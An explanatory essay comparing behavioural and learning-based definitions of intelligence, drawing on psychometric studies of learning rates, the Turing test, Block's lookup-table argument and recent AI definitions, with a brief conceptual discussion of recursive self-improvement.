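# Behavioural and learning-based definitions of intelligence, and what they imply for self-improving AI

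## What do researchers disagree about when they define intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some are performance-based, or behavioural, such as "the ability to solve hard problems", from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. Under these definitions, a system counts as intelligent for what it does on tasks, whatever produces the behaviour. Others are learning-based, such as the psychologist H. Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity", and concern how quickly or efficiently a system gains new abilities.

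Behavioural and learning-based definitions can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose a six-year-old knows little and does almost nothing well, but picks up a new card game in an afternoon. A tax accountant with thirty years' experience handles every ordinary return without a mistake, but has learned nothing new in the last ten years. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else. The engine ranks first on a test of chess, and the accountant ranks first on a test of work that people will pay for. If the test measures how quickly each learns to play an unfamiliar game decently, the child ranks first and the engine cannot play at all.

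In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Adaptation here means that a system changes its behaviour in light of its own past experience. The opposite of intelligence is then "having a constant and invariant ability". Wang does not think such an ability makes a system worse at its job, since a fixed routine is usually simpler and more efficient than an adaptive one in a stable environment. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of the definition but suggests that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, partly because people call human experts and some animals intelligent. That seems right as a point about ordinary usage.

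The engine is a harder case for intuition, because skill at chess is a sign of intelligence in a person. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, explains why the same inference fails for a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some general ability to learn it. A program's builders can instead write chess knowledge into it, or give it far more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime. Chollet says that priors (what a system knows or has built in before it meets a task) and training data let builders "buy" skill (how well the system does a particular task at a given moment). AlphaZero, for example, gained its skill at board games by playing against itself. Knight (2020) reported in *It's Called Artificial Intelligence—but What Is Intelligence?* that it needed millions more practice games than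 a person does and could not apply what it had learned to another area. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself the learning of many different tasks.

Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* proposes using "skill" or "expertise" for the ability to solve specific problems, and "intelligence" for the general ability by which a system gets its skills. Everyday speech uses "intelligence" for both. The book holds that the two are closely correlated in people, so using one word for both does little harm when describing them, but in machines the two are often not correlated.

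### Two axes

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, classify definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) along two axes. AGI usually means an AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. The first axis separates AI that can already do tasks from AI that can learn to do them. The second is scope, the set of tasks over which a definition judges a system. The paper distinguishes four scopes: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

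Several well-known definitions fit on this grid without much forcing:

- The charter of the AI company OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a matter of doing, over the important part of what humans do.
- Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, in a 2025 definition, ask for the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is again doing, over the range of human cognition.
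- Legg and Hutter's own definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Goldfeder and colleagues read it as doing, over anything a computer could in principle simulate.
- Chollet's definition, the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, belongs on the learning side, with a roughly human scope.
- Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues propose as a replacement for AGI, is the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans at any human task, and to adapt to useful tasks outside the human range as well. That puts it under learning, over anything important.

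Goldfeder and colleagues favour defining intelligence by learning, partly because they think learning is easier to measure than performance. An examiner can time how fast a system learns a new task, whereas a performance-based definition needs an ever-growing list of benchmarks. The advantage is probably smaller than they suggest, because the examiner still has to decide which tasks the system should learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task important or useful. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar objection to performance-based definitions, arguing that a result is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and that the party claiming to have reached AGI chooses the set. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further and describes the companies' definitions, such as OpenAI's with its emphasis on economic value, as political instruments.

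Chess is again the clearest example of how much scope matters. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player in history, but Goldfeder and colleagues argue that he is not good at chess compared with a computer. In their view, humans are bad at the game, and Carlsen is much less bad than the rest. They conclude from cases like this that human intelligence is not general, only well fitted to the tasks that mattered for human survival. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

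These positions are closer than they sound. The essay *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, grants that humans are not universal learners but points out that they are still far more general than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Generality comes in degrees and describes how widely and evenly a system's ability extends over the scope, not how well it performs on any one task. A specialist is strong on a small part of the scope and weak on the rest. A system can therefore become more capable without becoming more general, as Deep Blue's successors did.

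Fixing the scope still does not produce a ranking. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) imagine someone who lists every type of cognitive task, gives each a weight, and adds up a system's results into one number. One such model might give a system a score of 3.56, while another with equally reasonable weights would give a very different score, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to choose between them. On their view, the accountant, the child and the engine have different profiles of ability, and there is no further fact about which is the smartest. Their view still allows comparisons on a stated set of tasks with stated weights, but it implies that calling one system "more intelligent" than another is incomplete unless one of them is better at practically everything.

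### Where doing and learning overlap

Doing and learning are hard to separate, partly because an observer can only detect learning by comparing performance at different times. Suppose an examiner gives two programs an unfamiliar game and scores each of them out of 100 every day. One program scores 60 every day. The other starts at 10 and gains 10 points a day until it reaches 100, where it stays. The steady program has the higher average over the first ten days, 60 against 55, but over twenty days the learner leads by 77.5 to 60. These averages measure only performance, so a behavioural definition with a long enough test gives learning a good deal of credit without mentioning it.

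Performance-based definitions also involve learning. A system that has to perform in settings nobody prepared it for will have to learn, because no set of ready-made skills covers them all. Legg and Hutter say that the ability to learn and adapt is implicit in their definition for this reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals through the use of information, and add that success need not come on the first try, so their definition covers both performance and learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats learning, including concept formation and learning by watching others, as one of the abilities to test, so a good score on such a test reflects how well a system learns.

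Whether a system learns also depends on what "the system" refers to. AlphaZero's training procedure learned chess, while the finished program plays superb chess but does not get better by playing you. People who disagree about whether AlphaZero learns may therefore be talking about different objects. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for the large language models behind today's chatbots. They say that a comparison with an idealized learning agent should use the model's architecture together with its training algorithm, not the trained model, and should use the average score over a whole lifetime. In-context learning complicates this further, because a trained language model can pick up a task from examples in the current session while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

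Once the test is long enough and the tasks are new enough, researchers mostly disagree about whether to discount a skill by the amount of experience needed to learn it. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needed ten examples and the other ten million, a purely behavioural definition treats them as equals, while a learning-based one rates the first far higher. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) criticises both approaches. It argues that definitions based on the breadth of tasks count outputs without counting what it took to produce them, and that definitions requiring an AI to learn whatever a human can learn do not say how the learning is supposed to work.

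### Words and predictions about self-improvement

Much of this disagreement is about a word. The people who disagree about the chess engine can agree on everything it does and on how its makers built it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's point that an exact definition of a vague everyday concept should be judged by whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals, because it makes little sense to ask whether it is right. Scholars had argued for years over the meaning of "probability", and Carnap decided that they had two separate concepts in mind, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. Both are useful and neither can replace the other. "Intelligence" may well cover separate concepts in the same way.

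Researchers also disagree about what AI systems will do, mainly about self-improvement, in which a system changes itself or its successor so that some measure of its ability rises. A program that adjusts its chess strategy after each game improves itself in this sense, but it does not get better at making adjustments. In recursive self-improvement, each gain also makes later improvement easier or faster. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines than itself, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's later work on "seed AI", in which the capacity to improve grows as well as performance on tasks.

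Many writers expect such a process to end in superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds humans in virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues use a very demanding definition, in which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited in this way so that they cannot win by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain, such as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that came before AlphaZero.

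Wang doubts that "superintelligence" makes sense under every definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can overtake people, and perhaps must, because the machines' set keeps growing while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles for coping with too little knowledge and time, a machine that follows them may be much more powerful than a person, but there is no higher kind of intelligence for it to reach. Wang adds that nobody can usefully discuss whether an AI will improve its own intelligence until "improving intelligence" has a reasonably clear meaning.

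Suppose a general system rewrites itself for a year and becomes much better at programming but somewhat worse at everything else. We can say without an experiment that it is not a superintelligence, because the usual definition excludes anything so narrow. But no definition can settle whether a general system that improves itself would become a specialist like this or get better at everything.

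## In people, does learning fast go with performing well?

Psychologists disagreed over whether to define intelligence by performance or by learning long before AI systems existed. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist behind the first practical intelligence test, thought the essential faculty was judgement. In a 1905 passage that Legg and Hutter collected, he also calls it good sense, initiative and the faculty of adapting to circumstances, so his definition covers both doing a task well and adapting.

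In 1921, American psychologists each defined intelligence in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*. Edward Thorndike defined it by results, as "the power of good responses", judged by whether they fit the facts. He thought a test score was valuable only insofar as it predicted performance on other intellectual tasks. Lewis Terman warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass a given test. Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" also comes from the symposium. Rudolf Pintner described intelligence in terms of adapting to relatively new situations, which requires breaking old habits and forming new ones easily. S. S. Colvin equated it with the capacity to learn.

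The tests of Colvin's day covered vocabulary, general information and arithmetic, which people have already learned. Colvin argued that such tests still measure learning ability indirectly, because if everyone in a school has had much the same lessons, the pupils who know more must have learned more from them. Colvin recognised that this works only if the people tested "have had a common opportunity to learn" what is in the test.

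Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence is the most famous, and it sounds purely behavioural: "Intelligence is what the tests test." In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring offered this as a starting point, to be widened as observations came in. One observation was that children improve steadily on the tests but keep roughly the same rank among their classmates. Boring compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. In his view, people with less of it take longer to become competent. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and Boring inferred that they had become competent relatively late.

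That inference is from how fast people work through a test to how fast they learn a profession. The two speeds may well be correlated, but they are different, and Boring had no data on how long the surgeons took to train.

### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between different ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists call whatever the tests have in common general intelligence, or *g*. If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the best single summary score accounts for 55% of the variation among people across the tests, leaving 45% unexplained. One IQ score can therefore be informative about many tasks, but, as Thorndike pointed out, the best child in a thousand at mental multiplication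 will not be the best at verbal puzzles.

*g* describes differences between people. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of its best-known defenders, thought it was a mistake to regard *g* as a psychological process, because nobody could discover it by studying one person. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study by Schmiedek and colleagues in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. On days when a person did better than usual on one ability, they tended to do better on another too, but the link between abilities was weaker within a person than between people.

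Deliberate training can break the link. A typical adult can repeat back a string of about seven digits. Gignac and Szodorai describe two college students who reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, and one later reached 106. When other researchers trained people to remember digits, the trainees' memory for letters did not improve. A high score on one test predicts high scores on other tests much less well among people who have practised it than among people who have not.

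Raymond Cattell, who had complained that intelligence tests relied too much on acquired skills, divided general intelligence into fluid and crystallized ability. People use fluid ability to solve new problems, such as finding the missing piece in an unfamiliar pattern of shapes. Crystallized ability is the use of what one has learned, such as vocabulary. Many psychologists now use a model of human abilities that places both under *g*, along with memory, processing speed and several others. Some AI researchers have borrowed this model for tests of AGI.

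It is reasonable to treat crystallized ability as performance, but less so to treat fluid ability as learning. A test of fluid ability measures how well someone handles a new problem, usually on a single attempt, and not how much they would improve after a week of similar problems. Someone could solve a novel puzzle quickly and still improve slowly with practice.

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and thought. They count learning as only one of many parts of intelligence and criticise Chollet's definition for putting it at the centre. They also reject adaptation as the defining feature, because skin adapts to sunlight by tanning and birds migrate partly by instinct. Colvin raised the same difficulty about ants, bees and wasps in 1921, and dealt with it by counting only adaptations that an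 individual learns.

### Who gains most from practice?

Woodrow later tested whether intelligence tests measure the capacity to acquire capacity. For *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (1938), 56 people practised seven tasks for 39 days. The tasks included adding rows of numbers, solving anagrams, estimating lengths and crossing out vowels according to a complicated rule. They also took intelligence tests and tests of analogies, categories and an artificial language. Scores improved with practice, and the average for adding rose from 47 to 86.

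Woodrow then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors behind many correlations. A loading is the correlation between a score and a factor. The intelligence and reasoning tests all had loadings between 0.57 and 0.84 on one factor. The loadings of the seven practice gains on the same factor ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, and five of them were negative. With so few people, Woodrow treated anything below 0.26 as probably insignificant, so only the gain in crossing out vowels showed a noticeable relation to intelligence. There was also little sign of a general talent for improving, since no factor had a loading above 0.26 for more than three of the seven gains.

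Woodrow acknowledged that gains are hard to measure. Going from 90 to 95 may take a much larger increase in ability than going from 40 to 45, or a smaller one, and raw scores can't show which. Woodrow thought that a better scale would considerably change the conclusions about gains. Luck also distorts the results, because someone who has an unusually good first day appears to gain too little. Woodrow reduced this error by averaging scores over several days at the start and end, which gave them an average reliability of 0.94. In "The Ability to Learn" (1946), Woodrow concluded that the ability to learn could not be equated with what intelligence tests measure.

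Later psychologists disagreed about whether intelligence goes with faster learning. Jensen thought that faster mental processing might underlie *g* and make learning more efficient, and a 1990s statement signed by 52 professors includes the ability to "learn quickly" in its definition of intelligence. But Estrada and colleagues (2015) reported, much like Woodrow, that a general factor of intelligence did not explain how people's test scores changed with practice.

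People may show hardly any stable differences in some kinds of learning. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) reports four experiments on how people pick up sequences of movements without deliberate effort. Everyone learned, but when the researchers measured them repeatedly, nobody was consistently better than the others. Using the same method, the researchers found clear, stable differences in working memory and processing speed, which are both part of the usual model of intelligence. They acknowledge that their samples may have missed rare people with unusual talent, and that the result may hold only for this kind of learning.

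### Students who start apart

Much larger datasets come from educational software, which records every answer a student gives. Ken Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023). The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science, languages and computer science, from elementary school to college. For a student *i* practising a skill *k*, their model is

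log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × *T*

Here *p* is the chance that the student gets an exercise right on the first try, and *T* is the number of earlier attempts at that skill. The first bracket is the starting level and the second is the learning rate. In each bracket, the first term is an average, the second is the student's difference from it, and the third is the skill's. The model fits a straight line for each student and skill. This is somewhat like Wang's plot of a whole system's ability against time. The question is how much the students' lines differ in height (θᵢ) and in slope (δᵢ).

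The students differed a great deal in starting knowledge but apparently little in learning rate. The typical student began at about 65% correct, and each attempt added 0.09 on the model's scale, or about two percentage points at that level. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% correct, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. At the same percentiles for learning rate, students needed about 8 and 7 attempts. Koedinger's university, Carnegie Mellon, announced the result as *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, and Koedinger concluded that gaps in achievement come from differences in opportunities to learn.

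Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern among more than 15,000 students working on six mathematics topics in MATHia, a tutoring program made by the researchers' employer. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) found it in general chemistry, where the middle half of the students started between 54% and 69% correct and then improved at nearly the same rate.

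Whether students' learning rates count as "similar" depends partly on what the differences are compared with. In Koedinger's data, the gap in learning rate between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.018. That is tiny next to the differences in starting knowledge, but it is a fifth of the typical rate of 0.09. In the MATHia data, the same gap was less than 4% of the average rate for the area of composite figures. For the parts of quadrilaterals it was about a quarter of the average rate, and two employees would not normally be considered similar if one did a quarter more work per hour.

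The software also starts measuring only at the first exercise. Justin Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that students get a lesson before then, and the model treats whatever they learn from it as prior knowledge. Suppose one student understands fractions from the lesson and another needs a dozen exercises. The first has learned faster, but the model may give both the same learning rate and attribute the first student's advantage to prior knowledge.

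The most serious challenge comes from *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), which refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets. People usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to someone's first ten attempts is steep, while one fitted to 300 attempts is nearly flat. Within these datasets, the number of attempts at a skill ranged from a handful to several hundred. This variation was not random, because many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill. In one dataset, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the answers.

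When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across the 20 datasets where the comparison was possible, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed (−1.5%). In nine datasets they could also fit short and long practice sequences separately, and the short ones gave a larger spread in learning rates every time. They do not claim that the larger figures are the true ones, and they consider it an open question how much students differ in learning rate under equal conditions.

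It is well established that people differ greatly in starting knowledge, but not that their learning rates differ only slightly. These studies also compare learning with knowledge of the subject, not with *g*, so they cannot show whether people with high IQs learn faster.

Over longer periods, people with higher IQs do tend to learn more. Gignac and Szodorai report that intelligence and academic achievement share somewhat less than half of their variation, a correlation of up to about 0.7. Schooling is a form of learning, so this seems to conflict with Woodrow's near-zero loadings. High scorers may get more out of explanations than out of repetition, or small advantages may build up over ten years of lessons. Some of the influence probably also runs the other way, since there is evidence that education raises intelligence. None of these studies can separate these possibilities. The safest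 reading is that IQ predicts fairly well how much a person will have learned after years of ordinary schooling, but predicts little about how much they will gain from practising one particular task.

### Why an IQ score means less for a machine

Even that limited inference depends on Colvin's condition. Two children in the same class have similar brains, have lived about as long and have sat through the same lessons. If one knows twice as many words as the other, it is reasonable to think she picks up words more easily, because most other possible causes of the difference are roughly the same for both. Her parents may also have read to her more.

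Opportunities to learn are nowhere near equal for a child and a language model, or for two models from different companies. One model may have trained on a hundred times as much text as another, and both on far more than anyone could read. A large vocabulary is then very weak evidence of how easily either model learns a word. Chollet makes this point when he argues that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data, and Colvin's rule for mental tests already implied it.

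Gignac and Szodorai similarly separate intelligence from achievement, which is what a person has made of their potential in a field through instruction or practice. They class the American bar examination and the medical licensing examination as achievement tests, because candidates are expected to study for them. An intelligence test must use problems that the person has not practised. Developers often train AI systems on material that includes the contents of the tests, which turns even a real IQ test into an achievement test. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the systems of early 2024 showed achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence. Later systems may warrant a different conclusion, but high scores on familiar material would not justify it.

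The correlations behind *g* do not automatically apply to AI systems either. Psychologists found them by testing people, and the chess engine is already an exception. Gignac and Szodorai suggest looking for a general factor among AI systems by testing many of them on many tasks. Such a factor might well exist, but it could simply reflect differences in how much training data the models had, in which case it would not show which of them learns most from a given amount.

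Novel problems would help with both difficulties, but it is harder to check that a problem is new to a machine than to a person. An examiner can ask a student whether she has seen a puzzle before. For a language model, the examiner would have to search the training data and then decide how close a match counts as having seen it.

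## Can behaviour alone show that a system is intelligent?

The best-known behavioural test for machines comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which describes an "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version now called the Turing test, the other player can be anyone, and the interrogator has to pick out the machine.

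The questions can be about almost anything. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The player takes about 30 seconds over the sum and makes the kind of mistake a person might make, answering 105621, which is 100 too low.

On Turing's proposal, passing his test, the imitation game, is enough for a machine to count as intelligent, but not required. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but is so unlike human thinking that the machine loses the game. He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. The test therefore can't show whether a chess engine that cannot hold a conversation is intelligent. Saying that passing is "enough" also slightly simplifies Turing's view, because he thought the question "Can machines think?" was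 too meaningless to discuss and offered the game as a replacement for it. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), by Wang and colleagues, criticises people who turn the test into a definition, because animals and extraterrestrials could then never be intelligent, since they do not behave like humans.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Language models have since surpassed this prediction. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that in a 2025 study there, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human.

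### Block's machine

Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. A remark about someone's father might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. The philosopher Ned Block made the test stricter in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) so that his argument would not depend on gullible judges. Under his test, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligent" here means that it thinks or reasons at all, rather than that it is cleverer than something else.

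Block then describes a machine that meets this standard:

1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because there are finitely many things a person can type in that time.
2. They keep the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always says something sensible. To make the replies hang together, they might choose what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
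3. In the test, the interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The list would be very long. With a 30-character keyboard, a conversation of 1,000 keystrokes, or roughly 200 words, could be any of 30¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, which is about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ made sense, about 10⁴⁷⁷ would remain. For an hour's conversation, Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities each.

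Block does not think the machine's size matters. The claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly is about a concept, so a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute it. The machine has this capacity, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply before the conversation began.

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. In his example, a man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by playing each one's moves against the other. Anyone who finds this out stops taking the games as evidence of Jones's ability, although the moves are just as good.

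Psychologism allows a machine to be intelligent without working like a human brain. Block says that Martians who behaved like us but processed information very differently would still be intelligent, and that it would be chauvinism to deny it. He claims only that at least one kind of processing does not count as intelligent. He says that a machine of the same kind that arose by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, so the fault is not simply that other people wrote the replies. The machine's processing would still be too elementary. Block thinks intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps including general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he cannot say much more about it. His example therefore shows, at most, that a table alone is not enough for intelligence. It does not help us judge a system that is part table and part something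 else.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it is unintelligent. That is hard to defend in Block's set-up, at least for the length of the test, because the stored replies can be exactly the ones Aunt Bertha would have given.

### Would a test of learning exclude the table?

A learning-based definition would not exclude the machine if it judges learning by behaviour alone. Suppose the interrogator invents a card game, explains the rules and plays ten hands. The whole exchange is typed and fits into an hour, so the programmers have already covered it. They have worked out how Aunt Bertha would play after hearing these rules, and stored the result. If she would play the first two hands badly, ask a question about trumps and win the tenth, the machine does the same. Its improvement also depends on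 the teaching, because the programmers have stored worse play for conversations in which the interrogator explains the rules badly.

A lookup table could also pass any learning test that ends. Such a test is still behavioural, because the examiner scores only the system's outputs. It can unfold in only finitely many ways, so a large enough table could contain the right responses for all of them. A long enough test would defeat any given table, but a larger table could then pass that test.

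Someone might therefore ask for a test with no fixed limit. Block replies that people could not pass that either, because they die. People might be able to go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, but that is a theory about the mechanisms inside them, and a strict behaviourist cannot use such a theory.

Checking whether the machine's internal state changes would not be enough either. In one version, Block stores the conversations as a branching tree. Each remark the interrogator types moves the machine further along a branch, which changes its internal state, and its later replies depend on that state. If learning only means that experience changes a system's state and its performance then improves, this machine learns. But it never works anything out, because the programmers wrote down its winning tenth hand before anyone invented the game.

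Definitions of learning that exclude the table add a condition about how the system acquired its abilities. Chollet discounts whatever is built into a system, and all of the table's abilities are built in. Wang requires a system to cope with too little knowledge, but the table already contains every answer it needs. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* equates intelligence with the rate at which problem-solving ability grows, rather than its level at a given moment. The table's score at the card game rises during the test, but in another sense its ability is fixed from the start, so the rate is zero. An examiner who has only the transcript cannot tell whether the system's ability is growing or fixed.

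A learning-based definition can therefore escape Block's counterexample, but only by accepting his conclusion that it matters how the behaviour came about.

### What the size of the table proves

Adding one keystroke to the conversation multiplies the number of possible strings by 30. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the task of intelligence was to avoid this kind of explosion. In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of Block's paper, used their idea to amend the behavioural definition so that giving sensible replies counts as intelligence as long as the system does it without an exponential explosion of search.

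Block answers that this concedes the point, because the amended definition refers to what goes on inside the system. He also thinks the definition is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, a cleverly trimmed table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also work only because the problems we face are short enough.

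Finally, Block imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body to produce the replies you would give. It could keep going for a decade on the same equipment, without a combinatorial explosion, but he doubts it would be intelligent. He admits that he has not argued this fully. The intuition that the system isn't intelligent seems much weaker here than for the lookup table, and plenty of people would say the simulation thinks.

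Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns compactness into a number. The "intelligence density" of a system *S* is

*I*(*S*) = log *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*)

where *N* is the number of independent outputs it can produce, meaning outputs that do not help to predict one another, and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. Take a table with a reply for every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of roughly 1,300 bits each, so *C* is about 10⁴⁰³, while the logarithm of *N* is only about 1,300. The density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. By contrast, a short set of rules for multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers get, and its density grows without limit. Choi says that a system of this sort "knows" multiplication, while one that needs a longer description for every new answer has only memorised it.

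The raw density can be misleading. By Choi's figures, a single logic gate scores 0.25 and a table of the hundred single-digit products about 0.01, although few people would call the gate more intelligent. Choi relies on how the density changes as the tasks get larger, but this has the odd result that an adding circuit built for numbers of a fixed length does not know addition, because longer numbers would need more gates. Real brains and computers also have limits, so we can say they know arithmetic in this sense only if we idealise them somewhat.

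Compactness is more useful as evidence of intelligence than as a definition of it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile the standard view among philosophers that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence with the strong feeling that it would matter if a machine passed. Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, works out the longest test that a memorizing machine could support, given its storage size and how densely it can pack information. The calculation supplements a paper titled "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

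A table would become too large to store after about one sentence of conversation. The programmers can leave out foolish replies by the machine, but they must allow for anything the interrogator might type, however foolish. With 30 characters to choose from, there are nearly 10⁸⁰ possible inputs of 54 keystrokes, so a separate reply for each would take about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe. The programmers could save space by giving one reply to many different inputs, but they would then need rules for deciding which inputs belong together, and a machine with enough of those rules is no longer just a table.

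A physical system that copes with a few minutes of open-ended questioning is not looking up complete conversations. Some more compact process must be producing its replies, so behaviour is good evidence of how the system works internally if the examiner also knows roughly how large the system is. Behaviour is much weaker evidence if the questions are predictable. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations, combined with Weizenbaum's tricks, might do as well as most people in an ordinary test, where many of the human players would be bored or not paying attention.

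No language model is anywhere near large enough to be Block's lookup table, although *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that GPT-4 can seem to philosophers "like a thought experiment come to life". A model may still have memorised a great deal. *Representation in large language models* (2025) asks whether these models work by lookup, and notes evidence that large ones can store individual training examples as well as more general features. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer to 13 × 12, so problems that really are new help to show whether a model is relying on lookup.

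### A definition that accepts memory

One can also accept that memory is a perfectly good way of being intelligent. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce further examples of it. Suppose *S* is a set of genuine images in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli, and *Ŝ* is a set that a program has produced from them. A "distinguisher" *f*, which can be a human judge or another program, gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and a rule σ combines the scores for each set. The measure is

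Δ(*S*, *Ŝ*) = the largest value, over all the distinguishers *f*, of |σ(*f*(*S*)) − σ(*f*(*Ŝ*))|

If this gap is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, the ability is "ε-intelligent" for that concept. The Turing test is a special case in which the concept is human conversation and the distinguishers are human judges.

Ng says explicitly that intelligence does not require learning. Ng's example is a language model with fixed parameters and no randomness that still answers some class of problems correctly. Ng calls this model intelligent in that domain and "clearly incapable of learning". The claim that it cannot learn is doubtful, because in-context learning happens with fixed parameters and does not depend on randomness. The example works better if each question also starts a new session.

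Systems that rely on memorising or trying every possibility also qualify as intelligent if their outputs fit the concept. By this definition, Block's machine is intelligent at conversation. Ng treats learning speed, which Chollet measures, as a separate dimension, so a system can be highly intelligent but learn slowly, or the reverse.

The definition is consistent and separates performance from learning more clearly than most, but it also counts a great many things as intelligent. Ng accepts that a species producing new generations of offspring is a valid expression of intelligence. Under the formula as written, a photocopier that returned the examples it was given would have a gap of zero, the best possible result. Requiring new outputs would exclude the photocopier, but somebody would then have to check what the system had been given beforehand.

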